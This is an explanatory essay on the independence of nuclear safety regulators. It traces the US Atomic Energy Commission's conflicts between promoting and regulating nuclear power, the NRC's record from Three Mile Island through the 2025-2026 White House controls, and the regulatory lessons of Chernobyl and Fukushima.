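In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The plant would be a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and can produce at least as much fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool it. Engineers had little experience with such reactors, and the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test two months earlier.

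The safety advisers reported on June 6 that "there is insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could run the reactor at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public, though they did not call the design unsafe. They doubted that the information would be available before the company wanted to start the reactor, and urged the AEC to do more experiments.

The public learned of the dispute by accident. On June 28, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss was asking a House committee for money when the committee's chairman suggested that the company did not intend to build anything. Strauss replied that the company had already spent $8 million and would break ground on August 8, and that he planned to attend the ceremony. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read out the advisers' conclusions to show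 why the AEC needed more research money. He then described the report privately to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee.

Anderson's committee asked for the safety report. The AEC offered a copy only if the committee would keep it confidential, and the committee refused. The governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built, also asked for the report, and the AEC told him that it would be inappropriate to disclose internal documents. Yet the AEC's head of licensing had given the applicant a copy in June. The AEC published the report in October and admitted that asking for secrecy had been a mistake.

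The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the advisers because the company had agreed to run tests to answer their questions. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional" to stress that the company must settle the safety questions before it could operate. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

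Vance's explanation is strong evidence that promotion influenced a safety decision, since he admitted relaxing the usual standard and gave the programme's schedule as a reason. But he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and the experts disagreed about how much more evidence they needed. The advisers' chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to further research. The AEC could still refuse the operating licence, although that would be harder once the company had paid for a complete reactor.

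Three labour unions challenged the permit in what Justice William Brennan called the first contested licensing proceeding that the AEC had decided. The AEC kept the permit in force, but a federal appeals court set aside its order. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1961. In the Court's opinion, Brennan declined to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers when the company asked to operate the plant.

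The reactor, Fermi 1, began running in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, but no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. In 1956 Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and one of the advisers, had been fairly confident that experiments would answer the known questions about the design. He was more worried that a new type of reactor with no prototype would produce surprises, some from apparently trivial details.

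### The price of an insurance law

Anderson ordered the Joint Committee's staff to study the AEC's licensing and to consider whether Congress should give promotion and regulation to separate agencies. The staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Nearly everyone who understood reactors worked on building them, and few were likely to leave for a job that only involved checking other people's designs.

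They proposed more openness instead. Anderson drafted amendments to make the safety advisers a permanent body by law, publish their reports on licence applications and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three changes, but Anderson attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted.

That bill concerned insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other American industry but probably too little for a serious accident. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois unless Congress acted. The Price-Anderson Act, passed in August 1957, added $500 million of government cover per reactor. Nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident, and Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check".

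Walker and Wellock call the Act a regulatory measure with largely promotional motives, because it protected accident victims but its supporters chiefly wanted to encourage investment. The Act's reforms left the AEC in charge of both promotion and safety. The commissioners could still overrule the advisers, but no longer in secret. The AEC accepted these limits only because it did not want to endanger the insurance bill, so Congress could use the agency's eagerness to promote nuclear power as a way to improve regulation.

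### Emergency cooling

Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs would produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity, while operating experience came from plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent.

The AEC had treated the containment building around a reactor as the final barrier, which would hold the radioactive material even after a meltdown, but in larger reactors the melted fuel might get through it. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must quickly pump in more, or the fuel will melt. The AEC's safety advisers pressed it to investigate the risk, and in October 1967 a special task force reported that containment might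 fail if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose, but poor management, design changes and funding cuts delayed it. The AEC also moved money from the Idaho project and other safety research on existing types of reactor to the development of fast breeders, over the objections of the safety advisers and the regulatory staff. This is the clearest case of the dual mandate harming safety work. An agency responsible only for safety would have had no breeder programme to spend the money on, although Congress might not have given it the money.

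In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests with an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant's path, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations that engineers used to predict that emergency cooling would work. They did not prove that it would fail in a power plant, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

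The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Richard Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling before its task force had finished studying the problem. The rules were strict enough to force some plants to reduce their power. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called them vague, and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared the group's doubts.

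The AEC then held public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcripts filled more than 22,000 pages. The hearings led to small but important changes in the rules and made public how far the AEC's own experts disagreed. The AEC had hoped to settle the matter quietly, but the attempt probably damaged it more than the test results alone would have.

### Radiation and the environment

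In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory that the AEC funded, estimated that its radiation limits could allow 17,000 extra cancer cases a year in the United States, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They assumed that every American received the maximum average dose permitted for large populations, 0.17 rem a year. (The rem is a measure of radiation's biological effect.) For about 200 million people, the total comes to

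200 million × 0.17 rem = 34 million person-rem

Their first estimate therefore implies one extra cancer for every 2,000 person-rem.

The AEC replied that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from the effects of much higher doses, and that the whole country could not receive the exposure allowed at the edge of a nuclear plant. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC that the actual danger was far smaller. In 1968 most plants released less than 1 percent of the radioactive gases and less than 3 percent of the radioactive liquids that the AEC allowed. If all Americans received 1 percent of the permitted dose, Gofman and Tamplin's method would give 170 cases a year, and most people lived too far from a plant to receive even that.

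Gofman and Tamplin's better argument was that limits companies could meet so easily required little of them. In June 1971 the AEC proposed new targets for plant design that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Industry and many radiation specialists protested that the targets were unnecessary, while critics doubted that the AEC would enforce them.

Nuclear plants also warmed the rivers and lakes that cooled them, which could harm fish. The AEC said it had no legal power over hazards other than radiation, and federal courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed bills to give it that power, the AEC opposed them unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared nuclear power would lose business. In 1969, *Sports Illustrated* accused the AEC of protecting power companies' money at the expense of fish. Walker and Wellock call the article distorted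 and exaggerated, though the article was right that the AEC cared about the companies' costs. Utilities eventually built cooling towers and ponds at most new inland plants, largely because lawsuits and delays cost more than building them.

The AEC's worst legal defeat came under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental impact of their work. Because the AEC had too few staff to handle a surge in applications and feared further delays, it decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and to let its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if someone raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law.

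### The referee and the break-up

Seaborg resigned that month. His successor, James Schlesinger, came from the White House budget office and persuaded the other commissioners not to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting in Florida not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He said the AEC's job was mainly to act as "a referee serving the public interest".

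Congress had not changed the AEC's mandate, so Schlesinger was trying to make the agency independent in practice without a law that made it so. Many environmentalists welcomed the speech, but distrust continued. In 1970 the AEC had announced that it would bury highly radioactive waste in an old Kansas salt mine, without first studying the geology and groundwater thoroughly. The state's geologist objected, and by 1972 it was clear that the critics were right. The AEC was also still promoting the breeder reactor, so even under a new chairman it could not judge that project independently.

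Critics of the AEC's dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power wanted to break up the agency, and so did President Nixon. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably do it faster. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, its report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) cited growing criticism of the conflict between the AEC's two roles. In *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a White House memorandum recommending that President Gerald Ford sign the final bill, budget officials put consolidating energy research first among the bill's purposes and separating promotion from safety second. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could therefore back the same law while expecting opposite results.

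The Senate Committee on Government Operations described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the AEC spent $239 million on regulating and developing civilian reactors, of which $9 million, or 3.8 percent, went to regulation. By 1974 regulation received $54 million, or 14 percent. This was still much less than development received, but before Congress decided to separate the two, the regulatory budget had grown faster than the number of plants operating, under construction or planned, which rose from 104 to 247.

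The committee also tried to give the new regulator its own sources of knowledge. Under the original bill, the regulator would have relied on the agency that developed reactors, or on outside contractors, for safety research. The committee gave it a research office and access to the developers' laboratories. It expected the regulator's staff to grow from 1,400 to 1,923 and its operating budget from $54.4 million to $125.4 million, with safety research accounting for much of the increase. These changes directly addressed the concern about qualified people that the staff study had raised in the 1950s.

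Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over regulation, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and weapons. The latter became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

### Weaker safety and lost trust

The AEC's defenders can point to decisions that cost the industry money. It informally barred reactors from city centres, but accepted suburban sites. It required backup safety equipment and assumed the worst probable conditions when it judged how an accident might damage a plant. One utility executive compared its licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition, and such complaints suggest that the AEC did not simply serve the industry.

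The strongest evidence that the dual mandate weakened safety comes from particular decisions, such as the Lagoona Beach permit and the diversion of research money to the breeder. It is much harder to tell whether the mandate made American reactors more dangerous overall. No separate US regulator existed at the time for comparison, and one created in 1957 might have had too few experts to find the cooling problem, which the AEC's own advisers and laboratories found. The rush of orders also caused part of the AEC's weakness, and it would have strained any regulator.

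The damage to the AEC's credibility is easier to trace. It withheld the advisers' report in 1956 and the results of the cooling tests in 1971, when disclosing them would have threatened projects it was promoting. After that, people had reason to doubt the agency even when it was right, as it probably was about the danger from routine radiation.

The distrust also had causes other than the dual mandate. It grew during the Vietnam War, when many Americans stopped believing officials on any subject. After Victor Bond, a radiation expert at one of the AEC's national laboratories, debated a critic of the agency, a college student said that Bond sounded good but could not be believed because "he works for the government". The same objection would have applied to a scientist at a separate regulator.

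## Did a separate US nuclear regulator stay independent?

When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, it gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) no role in promoting nuclear power and protected its five commissioners from dismissal over policy. For the next half-century, most doubts about the NRC's independence were about its closeness to industry. Since 2025, they have mainly been about the White House, which now reviews the agency's draft rules before the public sees them.

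### Protections and remaining ties

The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, with one term ending each year. No more than three may belong to the same party. At least three must take part in a decision, and a majority must agree to it. The Energy Reorganization Act lets the president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Former commissioners and senior staff described these protections in a private discussion summarised in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026).

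A new president who inherits a full commission needs about three years to appoint a majority, unless members leave early, and the limits on removal prevent the president from shortening the wait. Commissioners also explain their votes in writing, so outsiders can see who disagreed and why. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia by four votes to one. Its chair, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the licence did not require the owner to make the safety changes that followed the Fukushima accident.

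The NRC kept several ties to the industry. It inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and their habits. Licensees fund most of its budget through review charges and annual fees. Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, so a utility cannot punish it by withholding payment, but plant closures leave fewer licensees to share the cost. The NRC also stations inspectors full-time at each plant, where they learn a great deal but spend every day among the people they inspect. To keep them from growing too close, the NRC limited how long each could stay at one site.

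Nuclear engineers have few possible employers, so they often move between the regulator and the industry. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Nuclear Power* (2026) that NRC officials and most of the outsiders it interviewed said competition from industry had affected the NRC's workforce more in recent years.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the fuel melted, but the containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

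The Kemeny Commission reported that October that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, more than four years after the split. For example, when a safety problem affected many reactors, the NRC could label it "generic" and go on licensing plants without solving it. The agency had also missed a warning. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling, but that reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pursued his concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year, but he got a hearing from two commissioners only six days before the accident in Pennsylvania.

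The commission's findings support independence from the programme more than political independence. It thought five commissioners managed the agency badly and recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could remove at will. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chair more power.

The utilities responded to the accident by creating their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, grade each plant and keep the results from the public. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO is not independent of the industry, but its members have good reason to want strict inspections, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

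INPO has worked partly because the NRC backs it with the power to shut plants. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect, as Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After the shutdown, INPO took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left.

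### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of certain reactors to look for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. It wanted the plants at greatest risk to finish by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

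In March, workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the cooling water, which was under high pressure when the reactor ran. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, concluded that the NRC had decided to wait largely because it wanted to reduce the shutdown's cost to FirstEnergy. He also found that the staff had behaved as if they needed absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law lets them act whenever they lack reasonable assurance that it is safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the finding about cost and defended the decision as a judgement about safety.

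FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. In the inspection model's terms, the agency had too little knowledge and too little willingness. The demand for absolute proof made the lack of knowledge worse, because FirstEnergy controlled most of the evidence. Political independence did not stop the NRC's staff from deferring to the company. The commissioners had full legal protection from dismissal at the time, and the inspector general did not blame political pressure.

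### Too slow and too strict?

Supporters of nuclear power have long made the opposite complaint, that the NRC stops companies from building. US companies have completed only three reactors in the past 25 years, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. Brett Rampal of the consultancy Veriten told ProPublica, "I think the NRC has been frozen in time." The NRC wrote most of its rules for very large reactors cooled with ordinary water. A fence of a certain height may be of little use for a small reactor buried underground, and a cluster of small reactors with modern controls may not need a fixed number of operators for each one.

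The complaint about outdated rules is stronger than the claim that regulation explains the lack of new plants. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who wants stricter safety rules, blames cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. Vogtle partly supports his view. Its owners received their licence in 2012, but the two reactors began commercial operation only in 2023 and 2024, so most of the delay came after the NRC had approved them.

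Both parties accepted enough of the complaint to pass the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024. It required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. This requirement is weaker than the AEC's duty to promote the technology. The NRC can still refuse a licence when that is necessary for safety, but the people who decide what is necessary will feel pressure whenever a president wants reactors quickly.

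The Act also gave the NRC more freedom to hire and pay staff, because Congress wanted faster reviews by qualified people. GAO found that in the next two years the NRC awarded 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses, about $18,600 each, but did not use its new powers over hiring and salaries.

### Two executive orders and a dismissal

In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to send significant draft rules to a White House office for review. Until then, an NRC rule was final once the commissioners had voted for it. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a draft now becomes public only after the NRC and the White House office agree on it, and that the president decides if they can't agree. A person who knew of the discussions told Camacho that the office wanted "no daylight" between the White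 House and the NRC.

The review makes political influence harder to detect. One former official described by Bowen and Ponangi expected that the public would still see the proposed and final versions of a rule but would no longer see the commissioners' votes, perhaps for 20 years or more. Another thought the law still gave the commission the final decision on safety, since the chair has one vote and cannot overrule a majority. But this official was unsure what would happen in a real dispute.

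The review has also delayed changes that companies wanted. The commissioners were ready in May 2025 to publish a draft rule for fusion machines, which join light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The White House was still reviewing the draft in February 2026.

Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy on May 23, 2025. Leaders of several nuclear startups had received drafts beforehand and a chance to suggest edits, according to documents ProPublica saw. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to cut its workforce, meet 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs and rewrite its regulations. The order also brought in an official from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the federal cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led.

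The orders also opened a new route to a licence. The Department of Energy or the military would approve a test reactor, and the NRC would then review the commercial version less intensively. In June, NRC chair David Wright met officials to discuss how this would work. Wright later told senators that Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" the other departments' approvals. Wright said he had replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." A person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen was proposing that both agencies do their safety reviews at the same time.

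ProPublica's records of another meeting that summer, at a government laboratory in Idaho, support Wright's account of Cohen's attitude. "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do," Cohen told Department of Energy staff.

The White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson on June 13. ProPublica reports that he had spoken out about the agency's independence, and Camacho reports that he had criticised cuts to the federal workforce, though neither report proves why he lost his job. In September the two remaining Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that Trump could fire them at any time if they opposed him, including over safety rules.

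Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, also left that summer, though she had argued for loosening safety standards she thought excessive and might have welcomed the new policy. Camacho reports that at a White House meeting, the president's personnel director made clear to her that the energy secretary was in charge of the NRC. Caputo cited family reasons when she resigned, but two people who knew her thinking said she resented being passed over as chair and was leaving either in protest or before Trump could fire her.

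The NRC also lost some of its independence from the Department of Energy, which descends from the half of the AEC that developed reactors. By early 2026 Cohen sat on a committee steering the rewrite of the NRC's rules, along with an NRC general counsel who had just come from the department. Two department officials told Camacho that the DOGE official had never told commissioners how to vote. But people outside the agency could shape its decisions without controlling votes if they could influence which proposals the commissioners saw.

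### Staff losses

ProPublica counted 443 people leaving the NRC and 57 joining it between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The agency had hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration. The losses were heaviest in the teams responsible for reactors and nuclear materials, and among staff with ten or more years of experience.

Other counts of staff losses are similar. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). GAO put the net loss at about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, most of it through voluntary retirement. The NRC told the Senate it had no plans for involuntary cuts. Still, some employees may have retired because of what was happening around them, and the government had offered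 employees money to leave.

Experienced staff provide much of a regulator's knowledge, and Crowell said that "interns and fellows" would replace them. At one licensing hearing, NRC lawyers withdrew because of "limited resources", which the judge said had not happened in more than 20 years. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

Fear may also make officials less willing to speak up. One official working on the new rules told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising a point that the industry or the White House would dislike. ProPublica spoke mostly to critics, many of them anonymous, so it is hard to know how common this is.

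### Electricity for AI

The administration wants to quadruple US nuclear output, largely because the data centres that train and run AI models need so much electricity. Cohen told the American Nuclear Society that losing the "AI war" would be like the Nazis getting the atomic bomb before the United States. Fear of foreign rivals also drove US nuclear policy in 1954.

The new demand also changes which companies have influence. Technology investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen support Trump and have put money into nuclear startups. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, sat on the board of the startup Oklo until the Senate confirmed him. The NRC had rejected Oklo's reactor design in 2022. Another startup, Valar Atomics, joined two other companies in suing the NRC to remove its authority over their reactors. Lawyers following the case had expected the court to dismiss it quickly, but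 ProPublica reports that Trump appointees pushed for a settlement. Cohen handed out Valar hats at the NRC until its ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules.

However, the industry is divided. A participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion said that TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos, which are developing new reactors, were content with the NRC. The participant said the companies behind the 2025 orders were not working with the agency and were unwilling to join INPO. Such a company would escape pressure from other utilities and much of the regulator's scrutiny.

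### "As low as reasonably achievable"

For 50 years, US nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to obey legal limits on radiation doses and keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. If a repair would give a worker half the permitted dose and a cheap shield would halve it again, the limit alone would not require the shield, but ALARA would if the shield were reasonable. Critics say nobody knows when to stop reducing doses, so companies spend heavily to avoid tiny ones.

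The Department of Energy dropped the ALARA principle in January 2026, and a memo signed by Secretary Wright said this would advance the department's discussions with the NRC about looser radiation standards. On July 15 the NRC proposed removing the principle from its own rules. Companies would instead have to take set precautions at set doses, with stricter measures as workers approach the limit. Ho Nieh, whom Trump had made NRC chair in January, said, "We're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). He said the limits themselves were not changing.

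Nieh was right about the general limits, but the proposal would also make exceptions easier. A company could sometimes ask for a higher limit on public exposure, and it could average some workers' doses over several years. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, objected to these changes in a letter of September 18, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They said they supported efficient regulation, but they asked the NRC to explain its reasons for each change, release the commissioners' votes and any staff objections, and say what evidence would make it restore a rule.

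Looser radiation rules could save companies money. A Department of Energy memo estimated savings on shielding of $1 million to $2 million for each Valar reactor. The memo concerned dose-limit changes that go further than the NRC's proposal, but it shows that officials counted the company's costs as a reason to change a safety rule. The change may still be justified. The effects of very low doses are hard to measure, and many experts told ProPublica that ALARA had sometimes been applied too strictly. But many prominent radiation health specialists opposed abandoning it altogether.

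### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the remaining protections

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the NRC's main legal protection in June 2026, a year after Hanson's dismissal. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, about which the Court had reached the opposite conclusion in 1935. It argued then that an official the president could fire at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

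Congress's other protections, the party limit and staggered terms, remain, but they depended on limits to the president's power to remove commissioners. The NRC now has three Republicans and two Democrats. If a president dismissed both Democrats and left their seats empty, the three Republicans could still make decisions. The party limit would stop the president from appointing a fourth Republican, but it would not require the president to appoint a Democrat. Staggered terms also offer little protection if a president can dismiss commissioners before their terms end.

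### The new rules in November and December 2026

Order 14300 set November 23, 2026, as the deadline for rewriting the NRC's regulations. The work involved 27 rule changes and 71 guidance documents, including a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* (Patel, 2026) calls the overhaul possibly the most consequential in a generation. The commissioners told a House subcommittee that they were on track to meet the deadline, and all five agreed that the NRC's independence was critical, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*.

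In October, the NRC completed what it called the first major change. Companies seeking a commercial licence may now reuse tests and analysis from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has approved. Critics feared that secret military data would keep civilians from checking the results. The NRC added a passage confirming that its safety standards still apply, and said the rule did not allow it to skip an independent review (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Guidance for applicants took effect on November 23.

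On October 30 the NRC announced a final rule for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. The rule is meant to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reports.

In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to concentrate on new designs and important safety questions. This panel of experts had warned the AEC about the Lagoona Beach reactor in 1956. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, and Nieh said it would focus the members' expertise "where it matters most", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The investment writer Gayed says in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026) that the change ends compulsory committee review of 85 licence renewals. The public can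 comment until December 17.

Focusing outside experts on new designs makes sense if their time is limited, but in a routine license renewal they may notice problems that the owner and the regulator have stopped looking for. Davis-Besse was an ordinary plant that had run for more than 20 years, and the acid that damaged it was a familiar hazard.

### The administration's case

Like Chief Justice Roberts, the administration argues that regulators should answer to an elected president. In its view, decades of excessive regulation have held back an industry the country needs. Every agency, not just the NRC, must now submit its rules for White House review. The White House told ProPublica in an unsigned email that commissioners "can be fired just like any other appointee".

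Nieh's own argument relies more on results. He says the NRC can meet the country's need for power without neglecting safety, and the agency has kept working with new companies. Acharya reports that by June 2026, after less than six months with Nieh as chair, it had approved a fuel plant for advanced reactors and a construction permit for TerraPower's project in Wyoming. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that an NRC official has also credited AI tools with shortening reviews. If the official is right, some of the extra speed comes from better methods and need not mean less scrutiny.

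Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance and supports many of the new rules, thinks the NRC was already getting faster before the White House intervened. She wants the administration to restore more of the agency's independence. Nuclear companies may come to want that too, because a president who opposed nuclear power could use the same White House review and power of dismissal to stop new reactors.

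### Political control and industry influence

Gilardi and Maggetti thought that an agency controlled by a politician should be fairly independent of the firms it regulates. This has been less likely at the NRC since 2025, because the president and the nuclear startups both want quicker licences and lighter rules. A company that can persuade the White House no longer has to persuade five protected commissioners. Some companies saw the draft orders early, which shows that they had access to the White House, and the Valar lawsuit suggests that officials were ready to help a company against the regulator.

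The evidence still does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The documents show that companies could suggest edits to the orders, but not which edits Trump accepted or whether those edits harmed the public. Some of the new rules may remove requirements that never made anyone safer. No published record shows the NRC approving a reactor that its staff had judged unsafe.

Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, welcomed the January 2026 guidance that lets NRC staff observe other departments' reviews and raise safety questions early. He expects the real test to come when the NRC receives a commercial application for a design that the Department of Energy or the military has already approved. NRC staff would have to decide whether to question another department's work, and the commissioners would have to decide whether to support their staff.

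## What did Chernobyl and Fukushima reveal about nuclear regulators?

The two worst accidents at nuclear power plants happened in countries where the safety regulator belonged to the same part of government that built or promoted the plants. Investigators concluded that this dependence contributed to both accidents. They also found faulty designs and bad decisions by the people running the plants, so it is hard to say how much a more independent regulator would have changed.

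### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its electrical supply. Four months later, Soviet scientists told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the main intergovernmental nuclear organisation, that the operators had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules. The agency's safety advisers largely accepted this at first, but after learning more about the reactor, they changed the emphasis in their report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7.

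The revised report put more weight on two faults in the design. In this type of reactor, cooling water absorbed some of the particles that sustain the chain reaction. Steam absorbed fewer of them, so under some conditions a rise in power made more steam, which raised the power again. The control rods, which should have stopped the reaction, took 18 seconds to go all the way in and had graphite sections below them. If a rod was fully withdrawn when an operator pressed the emergency button, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there.

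Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. The authorities had also approved the reactor's basic design even though it broke many of the Soviet Union's own requirements.

INSAG retracted some of its criticism of the operators. Soviet rules had not, for example, forbidden them to run the reactor at low power. INSAG still blamed them for changing the test plan on the spot and withdrawing too many control rods. But nobody had told them that the position of the rods affected the emergency shutdown, and the instruments for calculating the safety margin were about 50 metres from the control desk.

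INSAG concluded that the Soviet regulator "did not function as an independent component in ensuring safety" and could not resist pressure to produce electricity. In an annex, a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg explained that the state committee supervising nuclear safety was only three years old at the time of the Chernobyl accident and was part of the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the power.

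Shteynberg's commission worked for the regulator's successor, so it had a motive to blame the designers and ask for a stronger regulator. Its work was also risky. Shteynberg told NEI Magazine, a trade journal, that his superior had warned him of serious political consequences.

INSAG thought a thorough independent review would surely have revealed the design faults. That is plausible, since engineers had already found one of them. But the regulator would also have needed the power to close or rebuild reactors that the government relied on for electricity. The Soviet leadership ultimately controlled the designers, the plants and the regulator, so moving the regulator to another ministry might have achieved little.

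### Japan before 2011

Japan was a democracy with private power companies, but its regulator was also close to the nuclear programme. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work but could only give advice.

Officials moved between NISA and the rest of METI during their careers, and many later took jobs in industry, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had become executives or advisers at power companies over the previous 50 years. Officials who were strict with a utility could therefore annoy METI, their current employer, as well as a company that might later hire them.

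This closeness showed in how officials handled a warning about the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2000. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected the plant for General Electric, told the government that its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was hiding a cracked part. Officials gave TEPCO his name and asked the company to inspect its own reactors.

### The parliamentary commission's evidence

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power supply. A tsunami then flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level, 4 metres higher than the ground the reactor buildings stood on. The water disabled most of the emergency generators, and without power to cool the fuel, three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

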